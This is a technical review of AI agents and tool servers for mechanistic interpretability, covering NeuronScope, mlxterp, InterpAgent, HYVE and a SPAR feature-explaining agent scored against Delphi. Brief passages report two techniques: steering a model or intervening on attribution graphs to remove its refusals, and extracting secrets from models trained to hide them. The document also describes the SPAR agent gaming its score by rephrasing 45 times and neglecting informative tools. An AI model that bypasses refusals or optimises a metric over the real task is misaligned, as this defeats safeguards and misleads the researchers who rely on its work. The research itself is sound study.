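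These descriptions come from the developers, and there appears to be no independent test of either server's results. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, gives all four of NeuronScope's tool descriptions an A and finds no obvious gaps in the set. The grades cover the wording and scope of the tools, not whether an agent reaches correct conclusions with them. Few people seem to use the software yet. On 3 August 2026, NeuronScope had one star on GitHub, while TransformerLens had 3,750.

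### What one NeuronScope result supports

NeuronScope's documentation shows a `trace` call on GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The prompt is "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is", and the model correctly predicts "Tokyo". The tool returns these components:

| Attention head | Logit attribution | MLP neuron | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 9, head 8 | 4.07 | layer 10, neuron 97 | 7.84 |
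| layer 8, head 11 | 2.90 | layer 11, neuron 611 | 4.70 |
| layer 10, head 7 | −1.48 | layer 11, neuron 2997 | 4.65 |
| layer 8, head 10 | −1.40 | layer 10, neuron 1793 | 4.54 |
| layer 10, head 0 | 1.14 | layer 9, neuron 1460 | 4.42 |

The heads are listed by the absolute size of their contributions, so the list includes heads that work against the prediction. An agent may infer that head 8 of layer 9 writes a vector into the residual stream that directly raises the logit of "Tokyo" by about 4.07, and that head 7 of layer 10 directly lowers it by about 1.48.

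The attribution measures only head 8's contribution to the "Tokyo" logit, so the agent shouldn't infer that the head raises "Tokyo" more than other cities. If the head raised the logits of "Tokyo", "Osaka" and "Paris" by the same amount, it would still score 4.07 without making any of the three more likely relative to the others.

The agent also can't conclude that the logit would fall by 4.07 without the head. Removing head 8 may also affect later components that read its output, and a backup head may compensate for its loss. The agent has to remove the head to find out. The `patch` tool can't do this because it zeroes a whole component of a layer, so a call with layer 9 and `attn_out` zeroes all 12 heads. Only `circuit` removes single heads, and it chooses which ones to test by their attribution. To test a head with a low attribution, an agent may have to raise the number of results until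 that head is included.

Suppose `circuit` reported that removing head 8 lowers the logit by 1.2 (an invented number). The direct attribution would still be correct, but it would overstate how much the prediction depends on the head. For head 7 of layer 10, the agent should expect a negative drop, meaning that removing the head raises the logit of "Tokyo".

Neither result would show what information head 8 carries. The head might link Japan to Tokyo, or it might promote the names of capitals in general. The agent can get a hint by changing "Japan" to "Italy" and running `trace` again to see whether the same head now promotes "Rome". A stronger test would copy the head's activation from one prompt into the other, but NeuronScope has no tool for patching between two inputs.

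The neuron column needs a different reading from the head column. `trace` ranks heads by their contribution to the predicted token but ranks neurons by how strongly they activate. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit also depends on the direction it writes:

$$\text{contribution}_n = a_n \,(w_n \cdot w_{\text{Tokyo}})$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and $w_{\text{Tokyo}}$ is the unembedding column for "Tokyo". The formula ignores the final rescaling. If the product in brackets were 0.02 for neuron 97 of layer 10, its activation of 7.84 would add only 0.16 to the logit. A neuron with an activation of 1.5 and a product of 0.6 would add 0.9 but would not appear in the table. The tool's description calls the components in both lists "most responsible" for the prediction, although it states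 how each list is ranked. According to the same documentation, `circuit` ranks neurons by logit attribution, so the two tools can put different neurons at the top for the same prompt.

### One name for several operations

Researchers usually use "patching" to mean copying an activation from one run into another, but NeuronScope's `patch` takes a single prompt and performs zero-ablation. In other packages, the same words refer to other experiments. In chuk-ai's *chuk-mcp-lazarus*, an MCP server with 46 mostly small tools, `patch_activations` swaps activations between prompts, and the tool for zeroing part of a layer is `component_intervention`.

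| Word in the name | NeuronScope | Another package |
|---|---|---|
| patch | sets one component of a layer to zero | chuk-mcp-lazarus: swaps activations between prompts |
| trace | attributes the predicted token to heads and lists strongly active neurons | chuk-mcp-lazarus: tests which layers a prediction needs |
| circuit | lists heads and neurons with the effect of removing each one | mlxterp: runs three methods in turn, ending with one that prunes a graph of the model |

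The difference between the two uses of "trace" matters most for an agent's conclusions, because chuk-ai's `trace_token` runs an intervention and NeuronScope's `trace` does not. A careful agent can avoid the confusion by reading the descriptions, and NeuronScope's `patch` also returns a field that gives the ablation type as "zero". The risk is greater when an agent summarises its work, because a note that "patching layer 9 changed the answer" could refer to either experiment, and another agent or a person would need the original call to tell which.

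`patch` also accepts the residual stream as a component. Zeroing it at layer 9 deletes everything the model has computed up to that point, so the prediction will almost certainly change, but the change reveals nothing specific to layer 9.

### Fixed sequences

mlxterp is a Python library whose developers intend it for both people and coding agents. An agent imports it directly, without an MCP server. As mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* explains, its workflows chain several operations behind one function call. `behavior_localization` takes a model, a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then:

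1. runs direct logit attribution;
2. patches the MLPs;
3. patches the attention layers;
4. patches individual heads.

The function returns both a written account of the findings and the result of each step. Without this function, an agent would need at least one call per operation.

The sequence moves from large components to small ones, as a human researcher often would. Assumptions made at one step, including the choice of metric, also carry over to the next. The guide's example uses the `l2` metric, which presumably measures the distance between two output vectors. Such a metric would reflect any change in the output, including a change from "Rome" to nonsense, whereas the logit difference depends only on two chosen tokens.

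mlxterp offers two further workflows. `circuit_discovery` runs attribution patching (a cheaper approximation of activation patching), then activation patching, then ACDC, a method that prunes connections whose removal makes little difference. `feature_investigation` finds the SAE features active on a text, ablates them and, if the user supplies a dataset, looks up their top-activating examples. A `steps` argument lets the agent run only some of the stages. It could start with attribution alone and pay for patching later if the result justified it.

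The library can also set up an overnight loop in which an agent runs up to a chosen number of experiments. The researcher writes one file that specifies the model, dataset and metrics, and another that states the research question. The agent designs the experiments in a third file and logs each result with a hypothesis and a conclusion. The agent can therefore combine operations freely but is not supposed to change how the researcher measures success. The guide includes usage examples but no measurements of how well agents do with the workflows or the loop.

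### InterpAgent: sub-agents that find and explain features

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system whose callable units are themselves agents. A supervisor model passes a request such as "find features related to Spanish" to FeatureFinder, which returns a ranked list of SAE features. The supervisor then passes one of those features to FeatureExplainer, which returns a label. The supervisor's instructions forbid it to invent tasks or do any computation itself.

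FeatureFinder's main input is a folder of prompts sorted into categories, such as one file per language, and its output is a table of "marker" features for each category. The program records the activation of every feature on every prompt, rescales the values, groups similar prompts and tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the rest. It keeps a feature only if the adjusted p-value is below 0.001 and the difference in means is at least 0.3 standard deviations, among other thresholds. FeatureFinder thus applies the compare primitive to thousands of features and corrects for the number of tests.

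FeatureExplainer takes the results folder and a feature number. It proposes a label, writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some that should not, measures the feature's activations on them, and revises the label after failures. By default it runs three rounds with 24 test prompts. It is a *scaffolded tool*, which means it does part of the calling agent's work, in this case by having a model write the test prompts.

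#### Do the revised labels improve on the first one?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested FeatureExplainer on features of Gemma-2 models. For each feature, a language model wrote a label from the top-activating examples in a single step, then revised it up to four times. The researchers ranked all the labels on seven metrics, averaged the ranks and recorded whether the original or a revision came first.

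| Model that wrote the labels | Features | Original label first | A revised label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats the one-step label, but their results support this much less than they seem to, because each original label competes with as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance, or somewhat less often if the loop stopped early for some features. Gemini's and Claude's results are close to 80%. GPT-4o mini's original label came first in 36.6% of cases, well above its 20% share, so it usually did better than a typical revision. Comparing the original label directly with the final one on new examples would be a better test.

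The metrics are also noisy. One of them asks a language model to use the label to sort ten examples, five of which activate the feature. Another is Cohen's $d$, the gap between mean activations on the two kinds of example, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Two revised labels for one feature used almost the same words to describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but one received a $d$ of 2.24 and the other −0.72. Some metric names are also misleading. "Surprisal AUROC" is the difference between two average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is not an AUROC in the usual sense.

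Individual cases are more persuasive. The original label for that feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting and left out that the text was French, which all four revisions included. For another feature, labels about code and about medical research scored similarly, and FeatureExplainer reported that the feature probably had several meanings instead of giving it a single label.

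With GPT-4o mini, an average feature took 13 model calls, about 17,000 tokens and three minutes, and cost $0.006. The single-step label took one call and seven seconds. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando argue that a single agent would have to fit all the evidence from discovery into one context, which would make its explanations worse, whereas each sub-agent works from a clean context. Their experiments compare revised labels with single-step ones but do not compare the sub-agents with a single agent.

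#### What FeatureFinder found and missed

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested FeatureFinder's grouping step on 10,000 prompts in 20 languages. They compared its groups with the true languages using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. FeatureFinder's method scored 0.315, against 0.130 and 0.118 for two standard clustering methods. In a separate check with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language, all 18 settings scored between 0.016 and 0.031, barely above chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. An agent with only a few hundred prompts per category could not rely on this step.

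The search for marker features returned 8,353 candidates across five language families (our total). A language model then screened them for relevance and kept 69, fewer than 1%. These features were significantly more active on text from their category than on random text, as expected, because FeatureFinder had selected them for that kind of difference. The same procedure found a few features each for Python code, mathematical notation and harmful content.

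The most useful test was on a weight-sparse transformer, a network whose training forces most weights to zero so that single neurons are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues had earlier analysed by hand how this network closes quotation marks in Python code, and identified four important neurons in the first layer. FeatureFinder received 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax. It found two of the four neurons, one for double quotes and one for single quotes.

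FeatureFinder missed two neurons. One responds to both kinds of quote, so Marin-Llobet and Ferrando explain that it does not distinguish between their categories. The other acts at a point in the network that the program did not record. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the manual analysis took about a day, compared with under two minutes for FeatureFinder. But the manual study also worked out how the neurons act together in a circuit, while FeatureFinder returned only a list.

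In the last case study, they asked for a feature related to explosives, then steered against it in the chat version of the model. The model stopped refusing a hazardous request, but its answers to a harmless request and its refusal of an unrelated illicit one stayed the same. This is a causal test, which the language experiments mostly lack, but it covers only a handful of prompts.

### KnowThyself: a router to specialised modules

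*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) also divides the work among sub-agents, but a person uses it through a chat window. A language model first rewrites the user's question. A router then compares the question with a description of each module and picks the closest match. It makes this comparison using *embeddings*, vectors that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. One module displays attention patterns, a second examines activations by layer and head, a third retrieves passages from research papers, and a fourth runs standard tests for toxicity and demographic bias.

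In their example, a user asks how a model attends across tokens for the word "she" without supplying a sentence. The system writes a sentence about a woman named Maria going to the library, computes the attention weights and explains the resulting picture. The user doesn't learn how the result varies across sentences unless they ask for more. None of the four modules changes an activation, so the system can describe where a head attends but cannot test whether this affects the model's answer.

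The router may also choose the wrong module. Two of the four modules can display attention, and Prasai and colleagues list better routing between overlapping tasks as future work. Their demonstration paper reports no measured results, so it gives no error rate for the router or the explanations.

### Attribution graphs

Neither NeuronScope nor openinterp-mcp can produce an attribution graph, though OpenInterp lists a planned command for one in a separate package. The circuit-tracer library exports its graphs as JSON, which an agent could read, but it had no MCP server in August 2026, according to NeuronScope's comparison of such software. Its interactive view suits people better than agents. For example, circuit_tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* tells users to group nodes by holding down the G key and clicking on them.

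*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates that grouping. A language model receives descriptions of the graph's features and sorts the features into "supernodes", groups that each stand for one concept. On prompts about capitals that require an intermediate fact, such as the state a city is in, the supernodes included that fact in 97 of 100 cases. By automated measures, they were as interpretable as those people made. The procedure is fixed, so the model cannot choose further experiments.

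*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops, describes an agent tool for reading these graphs. A group of agents answers questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features by following edges through the graph over several tool calls. For each kind of task, the agents receive a prompt and suitable tools, which may include one for steering a transcoder feature. Tan and colleagues tested the system on finding spurious features, extracting a secret from models trained to conceal it, and getting past a model's refusals through interventions. It matched or beat the specialised baselines, none of which used the graph. This suggests that agents can get useful information from attribution graphs. However, because the baselines were other methods, the comparison does not separate the graph's contribution from that of the agents and their other tools.

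### Small and large operations compared

Small operations let an agent change its plan after every result. After the Tokyo example, it could try another country, remove a head or look at a different layer, even if no designer had planned for that order. But the agent must choose a valid experiment each time and carry it out correctly.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measures some of this burden. Its agent, HYVE, explains the components of 84 small transformers whose circuits the researchers already know. For each component, HYVE records observations, proposes a role and designs an intervention to test it. It makes the observations and runs the test in Python, using short helper functions for operations such as ablation and patching, its own code, or both. If the code crashes, HYVE receives the error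 message and can try again, up to five attempts in total.

| Model running HYVE | Code runs without an error | Correct descriptions of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 62% | 25% |

The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses. Khan and colleagues found more failures in later steps, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed or left a hypothesis unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but had the most trouble running them. Claude had fewer code errors than Gemini but described fewer tasks correctly, so code that runs cleanly is not enough. The error rate also doesn't count code that runs but measures the wrong thing.

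A packaged operation can prevent some of these mistakes. NeuronScope, for example, does not automatically use the graphics chip on Apple computers, because PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic, can return wrong values there without warning. An agent that wrote its own code might never discover the problem. A tested workflow such as mlxterp's also prevents the agent from forgetting a stage or accidentally patching the wrong layer.

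Large operations fail differently, because their designers decide in advance what counts as an answer. FeatureFinder looks for features that separate categories, so it missed the neuron that two categories share. Before FeatureExplainer proposes a label, it uses a language model to check whether the feature relates to any of the topics under study, and it stops if the feature doesn't. This saves money on irrelevant features but also discards unexpected ones, which might be the most useful in an open-ended investigation. For example, if a feature separates French from German prompts because of a formatting difference, investigating it could show the agent a flaw in its dataset.

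None of these projects gave the same agent a small and a large version of one operation, so they don't show which size leads to more correct findings. They suggest that a large operation loses less information when it returns its intermediate results. mlxterp returns every stage's results and lets the agent run stages separately, so an agent that doubts the final list of heads can check the patching scores behind it. If openinterp-mcp's protocol gives an agent only the verdict "weak-causal", the agent can't tell whether the effect was small at every strength or large at just one.

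## A feature-explaining agent with the tools of a human researcher

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that, like InterpAgent's FeatureExplainer, writes a short explanation of what an SAE feature represents. They did the work in the autumn 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs researchers with mentors. FeatureExplainer runs one fixed loop, but this agent chooses among small tools that copy what a person does on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many published SAEs. There, a researcher can read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, see which output tokens it promotes, try new sentences and steer the model.

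The agent scored about as well as Delphi, a one-step method that uses none of these tools. Human experts who had access to the whole website scored well below both. These results depend heavily on the scoring method.

### Delphi and its scores

Delphi is an open-source library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

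1. The program runs a large body of text through the target model and records when each feature activates.
2. For each feature, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the feature, marks the active tokens and lists their activations.
3. A language model reads the passages and writes a short explanation of what they have in common.
4. A language model acting as the scorer uses the explanation to classify other passages, some of which activate the feature and some of which don't.

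The scorer performs two tasks. In *detection*, it reads whole passages and decides whether each one activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. If the explanation is "the tight end position in American football", the marks should be around "tight end", not "to the". An explanation that names the right tokens but is vague about context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, Paulo and colleagues report that "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

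With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, accuracy is the average of two rates:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

An explanation taken from another feature at random scores about 0.51 on both tasks. Delphi's median scores were around 0.75 on a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B. A third score, *embedding*, is high if the explanation's embedding is closer to those of the active passages than to those of the inactive ones. It needs no judgement by a language model.

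EleutherAI describes an explanation as a classifier that should accept most active text and reject most inactive text. Delphi tests the second requirement only weakly because it picks the inactive passages at random. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but a scorer following it will rarely make a mistake because few random passages contain "stop". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that inactive sentences chosen for their similarity to active ones expose such errors more effectively.

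### Where Delphi's explanations failed

Before building the agent, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They required an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, be one or two sentences long, hold up against edge cases, have clear boundaries and state any clear effect on the output. By their own judgement, 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed:

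| Failure | Explanations | Tools meant to address it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the explanation is too broad or too narrow | 7 | `verify_hypothesis`, `get_quantile_examples`, `get_non_activating_examples` |
| Output-centred feature: the explanation describes inputs, but the feature is mainly about the next token | 7 | `latent_info`, `steer_generation` |
| Factual error | 2 | `score_explanation`, repeated rounds of revision |
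| Unclear or too long | 3 | `remember_insight`, `recall_insights` |

In one of the factual errors, Delphi explained feature 36 as detecting short substrings, but the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". Its explanation of feature 44 was correct but took 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne described the pattern in 14 words, as information about time in formal event announcements.

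Feature 11 is output-centred. It activates when the next token is likely to relate to applications, so the preceding text may have little in common across examples. Delphi doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes, so the model writing the explanation has to find a pattern in the inputs alone.

### The tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne packaged the tools as an MCP server connected to Delphi's stored activations and scoring code. `get_quantile_examples` returns passages from across the range of activation strengths, and `get_non_activating_examples` returns passages that don't activate the feature, including some that resemble those that do. Both perform the locate primitive, and together they let the agent compare text that activates the feature with text that doesn't.

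They found `verify_hypothesis` the most useful tool. It measures the feature's activation on newly written text and supports four kinds of test:

- *Positive tests* use text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
- *Negative tests* use text that should not. In one run, the agent suspected that a feature was about recorded evidence, so it tested sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" was enough.
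- *Contrastive pairs* differ only in the element that the hypothesis names, so a difference in activation is easier to attribute to that element.
- *Break tests* use unusual or borderline cases designed to prove the current hypothesis wrong.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another agent that explains features, used such tests to narrow a label from Neuronpedia. The label for one feature was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

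The next two tools are for studying the feature's effects. `latent_info` provides the tokens that the feature promotes. The standard way to find them is to apply the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of to an activation.

`steer_generation` steers the target model by strengthening or suppressing the feature. To find a suitable strength, the tool compares the steered and normal output probabilities using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Strengths of about 2 to 3 worked best, and higher values produced gibberish.

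`score_explanation` runs the scoring during an investigation, so the agent can revise its explanation after seeing the result. Parkhamchuk and Payne added the last two tools after they noticed that the agent made useful observations early in a run but left them out of its final answer. The agent saves an observation with `remember_insight` and retrieves the saved list with `recall_insights` before writing the explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne say this consistently improved the output, but they give no figures.

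### Results on 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi and with interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia, including its prompt testing and steering tools. Each method explained the same 27 features.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
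| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The difference of 2.2 percentage points between Delphi and the agent is too small to rank them, since each came first on 13 features. The gap between the humans and both automated methods is much larger, but the project's summary overstates it by comparing the humans' detection score of 58%, rather than their average of 67.6%, with the other two methods' averages.

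All 27 features come from one layer of one model. At least one, feature 11, was also among the 50 whose failures shaped the tools, which if anything should have helped the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated explanations and acted as the scorer, and explanations in its own style may be easier for it to apply than a person's. Scores can also depend on the scorer's size. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to two Llama models, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.70 with the 8-billion one.

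The agent did produce some better explanations for features where Delphi had failed. Delphi attributed feature 6 to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. For feature 20, the agent replaced a long list of tokens with the main pattern and noticed a link to paragraph breaks that Delphi had missed. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's explanations shorter and easier to read, though the wrong ones tended to be too specific.

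### Why careful explanations scored badly

Feature 1 responds mainly to the phrase "so far". Delphi's explanation was just that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which also included "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%.

The extra detail should barely have lowered the score. Anyone who applied the human explanation correctly would still accept every passage with "so far" and would lose points only on inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date". If half of the passages were inactive, about three quarters of those would have to contain one of the two phrases to cause a drop of 38.5 points, which is very unlikely unless someone chose the passages for that purpose. More likely, the scorer failed to apply the longer explanation. For example, a scorer that rejected every inactive passage but recognised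 only 18% of the active ones would get 59%.

Even with a scorer that applied the explanation perfectly, including the extra phrases would raise the score only slightly. If "thus far" and "to date" made up 5% of the active passages, covering them would add at most 2.5 points.

Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that this happens often when people investigate carefully. A feature's strongest activations tend to look clean, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. An explanation that covers the weaker activations too needs qualifications, which make it harder to use as a rule for sorting passages. The human explanation of feature 7, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, had seemed accurate in manual tests but scored only 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a detection score of 30.5% means reversing all the scorer's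 answers would have given 69.5%.

The human explanation of feature 11 failed for a different reason. It correctly described what the feature predicts, but scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. The scorer has to guess from a passage whether Gemma would predict a word about applications next. EleutherAI had already described this problem, using the example of a feature that promotes gendered pronouns, and concluded that such explanations need a causal score.

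In a study by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations of 100 features scored almost the same as Llama 70B's. The median scores were 0.75 for humans and 0.76 for Llama on fuzzing, and 0.74 for both on detection. The SPAR project used different models, SAEs and scorers, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. But the comparison suggests that the people in the SPAR project scored low partly because they wrote for the five criteria, which include edge cases and effects on the output.

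### How the score affected the choice of tools

About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were output-centred, but the agent rarely used either of its two tools for recognising them. Steering could show that a feature promotes words about applications, but adding this to the explanation would not raise the detection or fuzzing score and might lower it. The agent could see those scores through `score_explanation`, so it had little reason to steer. Agents in the AuditBench experiments also neglected useful tools when auditing other models.

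The same incentive affected how the agent spent its time. In its run on feature 7, it looked up the feature's basic data and guessed that the feature had several meanings. It then ran five rounds of tests on four theories. After that it stopped investigating and rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row to gain 2%. In several other runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. This may be partly because the runs took 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, which left early findings far back in the context.

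The developers were under similar pressure. As they revised the agent's instructions to improve its results, its explanations became more like Delphi's. They also wrote a simple script that tried several styles of explanation for each feature and kept the highest-scoring one. The script outperformed both Delphi and the agent without forming or testing a hypothesis. Some of its advantage may be luck, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Even so, an agent judged on these scores gains more from trying different wordings than from running experiments.

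EleutherAI had earlier given explaining models more of the information that a person might consult on Neuronpedia, but these scores did not improve significantly. The models tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations.

### Fixed tools or a notebook

Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving the agent a Jupyter notebook with full access to the SAE, as projects such as Scribe and Seer do for other tasks. They chose fixed tools for three reasons. The agent already cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, and they expected that writing code would make it slower and more expensive. Separate tool calls also leave a transcript that a person can read and debug. Finally, addressing the failures they had identified required particular kinds of evidence, such as weaker activations or promoted tokens, rather than arbitrary computation.

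They did not compare the two designs, so the cost argument is an untested prediction. But the readable transcripts were useful, because a series of 45 rephrasings is easy to spot in a list of tool calls.

Even with fixed tools, the agent is expensive compared with Delphi. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a feature with Llama 70B costs about $0.0002, and that scoring it with detection and fuzzing costs just over one cent. Running the agent on all 16,000 features of the SAE in this study would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000. The agent therefore makes more sense for a few features that matter to an investigation, or for those that Delphi explains badly, than for labelling an entire SAE.

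### Poor features or a poor scorer?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the features limits every method. A feature may respond to several unrelated patterns, or training may split one concept across several features. In *absorption*, a general feature does not activate when a more specific one does. For example, a "maths" feature may fail to activate on algebra. No single sentence can describe such features well, however good the investigator. Parkhamchuk and Payne call their results weak evidence for this view.

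They support it by grouping the 27 features according to token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its most common token.

| Token concentration | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

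All three methods did worst on the features with the least concentrated activations. A flawed scorer could also produce this pattern. If a feature responds mostly to one token, the explanation can name that token and the scorer only has to check for it. A feature that responds to many tokens may represent a coherent concept but still need an explanation that is harder for the scorer to apply.

The low human scores don't show a ceiling either. If Delphi and the agent had reached the highest possible score, careful experts should have come close to it instead of finishing 14 to 16 points lower. The script's higher scores also suggest that Delphi and the agent could have scored higher. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* likewise reports that agents which tested and revised their explanations predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features.

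There is independent evidence that some features are poor. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using explanations. They showed a language model passages that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how often the feature activated on the new text. When a feature failed to activate, human raters still found 79% of the new passages indistinguishable from the originals, so the failures were mostly due to the feature rather than the new text. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, only 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages. Poor sensitivity was therefore much less common than Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest when they cite this study as showing that most interpretable features have it. The true share could be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues had filtered out rare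 features and those that needed long contexts. But they studied an SAE with a million features and found that sensitivity is better in smaller SAEs, and the one in the SPAR project is smaller.

The evidence against the scorer is stronger, because changing the score can change which method looks best. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) steered a model with a feature and with two random other features, then asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the feature's description. For SAE features from Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating passages and 56.5% with descriptions based on promoted tokens, compared with 33% for guessing. The passage-based descriptions did better on a test of which inputs activate the feature. Combining both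 kinds of evidence gave the best results overall, and an agent with both `get_quantile_examples` and `latent_info` could do the same if its score rewarded it.

Han and colleagues found a similar dependence when they compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step explanations. They measured how well each explanation predicts activations on existing text and what share of sentences written from it strongly activate the feature. For ten features at layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, SAGE raised the first score only from 0.65 to 0.70 but the second from 0.30 to 0.80. The second score favours SAGE somewhat, since the agent writes and tests such sentences during its investigation, but it also measures whether an explanation has the right boundaries.

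A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature is meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the automated scores were similar to those for trained models.

Feature quality probably limits some explanations, especially for features with noisy, scattered activations. But it can't explain why adding two phrases to "so far" lowered the score by 38.5 points, since the feature was the same in both cases. People could test whether the scorer is the problem by applying the human explanations to the same passages. If they sorted the passages correctly where Claude Haiku 4.5 failed, the scorer would be the cause, but if they also failed, the cause would be the explanation or the feature.

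## A circuit-analysis agent with four fixed tools

The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built explains one SAE feature at a time. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that explains *circuits*, groups of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task. Researchers usually analyse a circuit by finding the components that matter for the task, then working out what each one does. Automatic methods exist for finding the components, so this agent starts with a finished list of components and 20 example prompts. It describes each component, and a separate step groups components with similar functions.

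The best-known circuit performs *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". According to the original study of GPT-2 small, several kinds of attention head detect that "John" appears twice. *S-inhibition heads* use this signal to steer later heads away from "John", the subject. *Name-mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two *negative name movers* make the model less likely to output the name they attend to.

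### The four functions

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and has four fixed functions instead of MAIA's Python library.

| Function | Main arguments | Returns | Task primitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_token_indices_in_prompt` | prompts | each token and its position number | none: supplies positions to the other tools |
| `attention_map_generation` | prompts, a position in each, heads | how strongly each head attends from that position to other tokens | locate |
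| `logit_lens` | prompts, a position in each, heads or MLPs | the tokens that the component's output favours | locate |
| `run_patching` | original and counterfactual prompts, a position in each, heads or MLPs | changes in token probabilities after the patch | intervene |

The agent needs the token lookup because the other three functions take positions as numbers, and it cannot otherwise see how the target model divides a prompt. A name may be one token or several, and a marker at the start of the text may shift every position by one, so an agent that guessed a position could measure the wrong token.

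Even the documentation for `run_patching` contains this kind of mistake. Its example patches position 10 in a prompt about the capitals of France and Italy and labels it "Italy". If each word and full stop is one token, counting from zero, position 10 is "city" and "Italy" is at position 12.

The documentation also explains how to interpret a patch. If the correct token becomes less likely, the component was supporting it, and if the token becomes more likely, the component was suppressing it. No change can mean that the component has no influence, or that both prompts gave it the same relevant information, so the agent should try other counterfactuals. This advice could prevent the common error of ruling out a component because one patch had no effect. However, the function reports changes in probability rather than logit differences, so the agent may overlook the negative name movers.

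### One round of experiments

In each round, the agent reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests experiments, giving a purpose for each experiment. Its instructions require patching. The agent finishes by submitting a final hypothesis instead of requesting more experiments.

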